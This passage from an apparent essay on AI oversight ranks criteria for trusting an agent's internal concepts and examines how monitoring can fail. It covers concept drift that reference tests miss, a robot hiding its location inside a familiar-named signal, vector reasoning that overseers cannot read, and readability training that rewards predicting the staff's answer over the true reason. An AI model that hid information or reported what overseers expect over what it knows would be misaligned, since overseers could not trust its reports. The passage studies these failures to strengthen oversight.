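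Stability matters because an agent that keeps learning can invalidate every earlier test. It ranks third, below truth, because an overseer can repeat the tests after each round of training, whereas a stable concept that was false to begin with stays false. An overseer can measure a change by labelling the same situations with the old concept A and the new concept B and computing H(A | B) + H(B | A), which is zero only if each determines the other. Suppose the robot's "person" signal used to mean "lamp on" and now means "lamp on and robot at the dock". Over all eight states, the sum is 1.19 bits. If the robot is at the dock in all of the overseer's reference situations, the sum is 0 and the overseer misses the change.

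Stability is also not always desirable. The agent in the corridor was right to change its model when it found a fifth cell. And a concept can stay the same while the world changes. If the warehouse puts the lamp on a timer, the robot's signal still means "lamp on" but no longer indicates that someone is there.

Bounded translation error ranks fourth, mainly because the available bounds are averages. Suppose a bound guarantees that at most 0.1 bits of doubt remain about whether a person is present. If people are present one time in a hundred, there are only 0.08 bits of doubt to begin with, so a translation that always answers "nobody" meets the guarantee. The argument for ranking this criterion higher is that a bound would hold for any future model that met its conditions, so the overseer would not have to test each one. If researchers could prove bounds for the worst case, or separately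 for the rare cases that matter, this criterion should rank above stability.

Readability is the least important criterion, because a familiar label can be false and people can learn unfamiliar concepts or use tools to translate them, as the grandmasters' partial success with AlphaZero's ideas suggests. The agent's final reports should still be readable, since somebody has to act on them, perhaps within seconds, and a true account is of little use if nobody can follow it in time. This is the best argument for ranking readability higher, but it doesn't require every concept inside the agent to be readable.

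### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

When a language-model agent writes out its reasoning, an overseer can read it. But researchers have also built models that pass a vector of numbers from one reasoning step to the next without turning it into words. A word fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can carry up to 65,536 bits. A model may not use all of that capacity, but an overseer can't learn what the vector contains by reading it.

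By the ranking above, this loss matters less than it seems if the overseer can still establish coverage and truth by other means. Probes and swaps work on vectors as well as on the activations behind written words. But the overseer needs a hypothesis about what to look for, whereas written reasoning sometimes reveals a consideration the overseer had not thought to ask about. The features that current methods extract also often fail on new inputs.

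A model's written reasoning may also fail to reflect what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues thought language models might become harder to understand as they improved, making it less and less clear whether the models were explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say. An overseer therefore has to test a model's words against its behaviour too. A model that reasons in vectors and then reports in words raises the same problem as the SmartVault's reporter.

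### What happens when readability becomes a training target?

Rewarding an agent for readability can make its reports less truthful. Suppose the parcel robot gives a reason each time it stops, and its readability score is the share of cases in which that reason matches the one staff would give after watching the camera. If the staff are right 95% of the time, a robot that always gives its true reason scores 95%, and one that correctly predicts what the staff will say scores 100%. Training on the score therefore pushes the robot towards giving the staff's answer, which differs from the true reason only in the cases that the staff misunderstand. Before training, a high score was some evidence that the robot's reasons were both clear and true. Afterwards it is weaker evidence of truth, because the training selected directly for agreement with the staff.

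A score that rewards familiar concept names has a different weakness, because it can miss information hidden under those names. The robot described earlier, which hid its location in its reported "probability of holding the parcel", would get a perfect score because the name was familiar and every report was right about the parcel.

Pressure for readability can also reduce coverage. If the robot has found a useful warning sign that nobody has a word for, such as a pattern of vibrations that precedes a falling pallet, dropping it raises the readability score but leaves the robot less able to anticipate falling pallets.

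Training for readability may still be worthwhile when it is hard for an agent to score well with an inaccurate explanation. One option is to show people the agent's explanation and score it by how well they predict what the agent will do in new situations, including some in which the overseer has changed one of the agent's internal signals. An explanation that merely sounds right will often lead to wrong predictions. This score covers only the situations the testers choose, so an overseer should keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the result.
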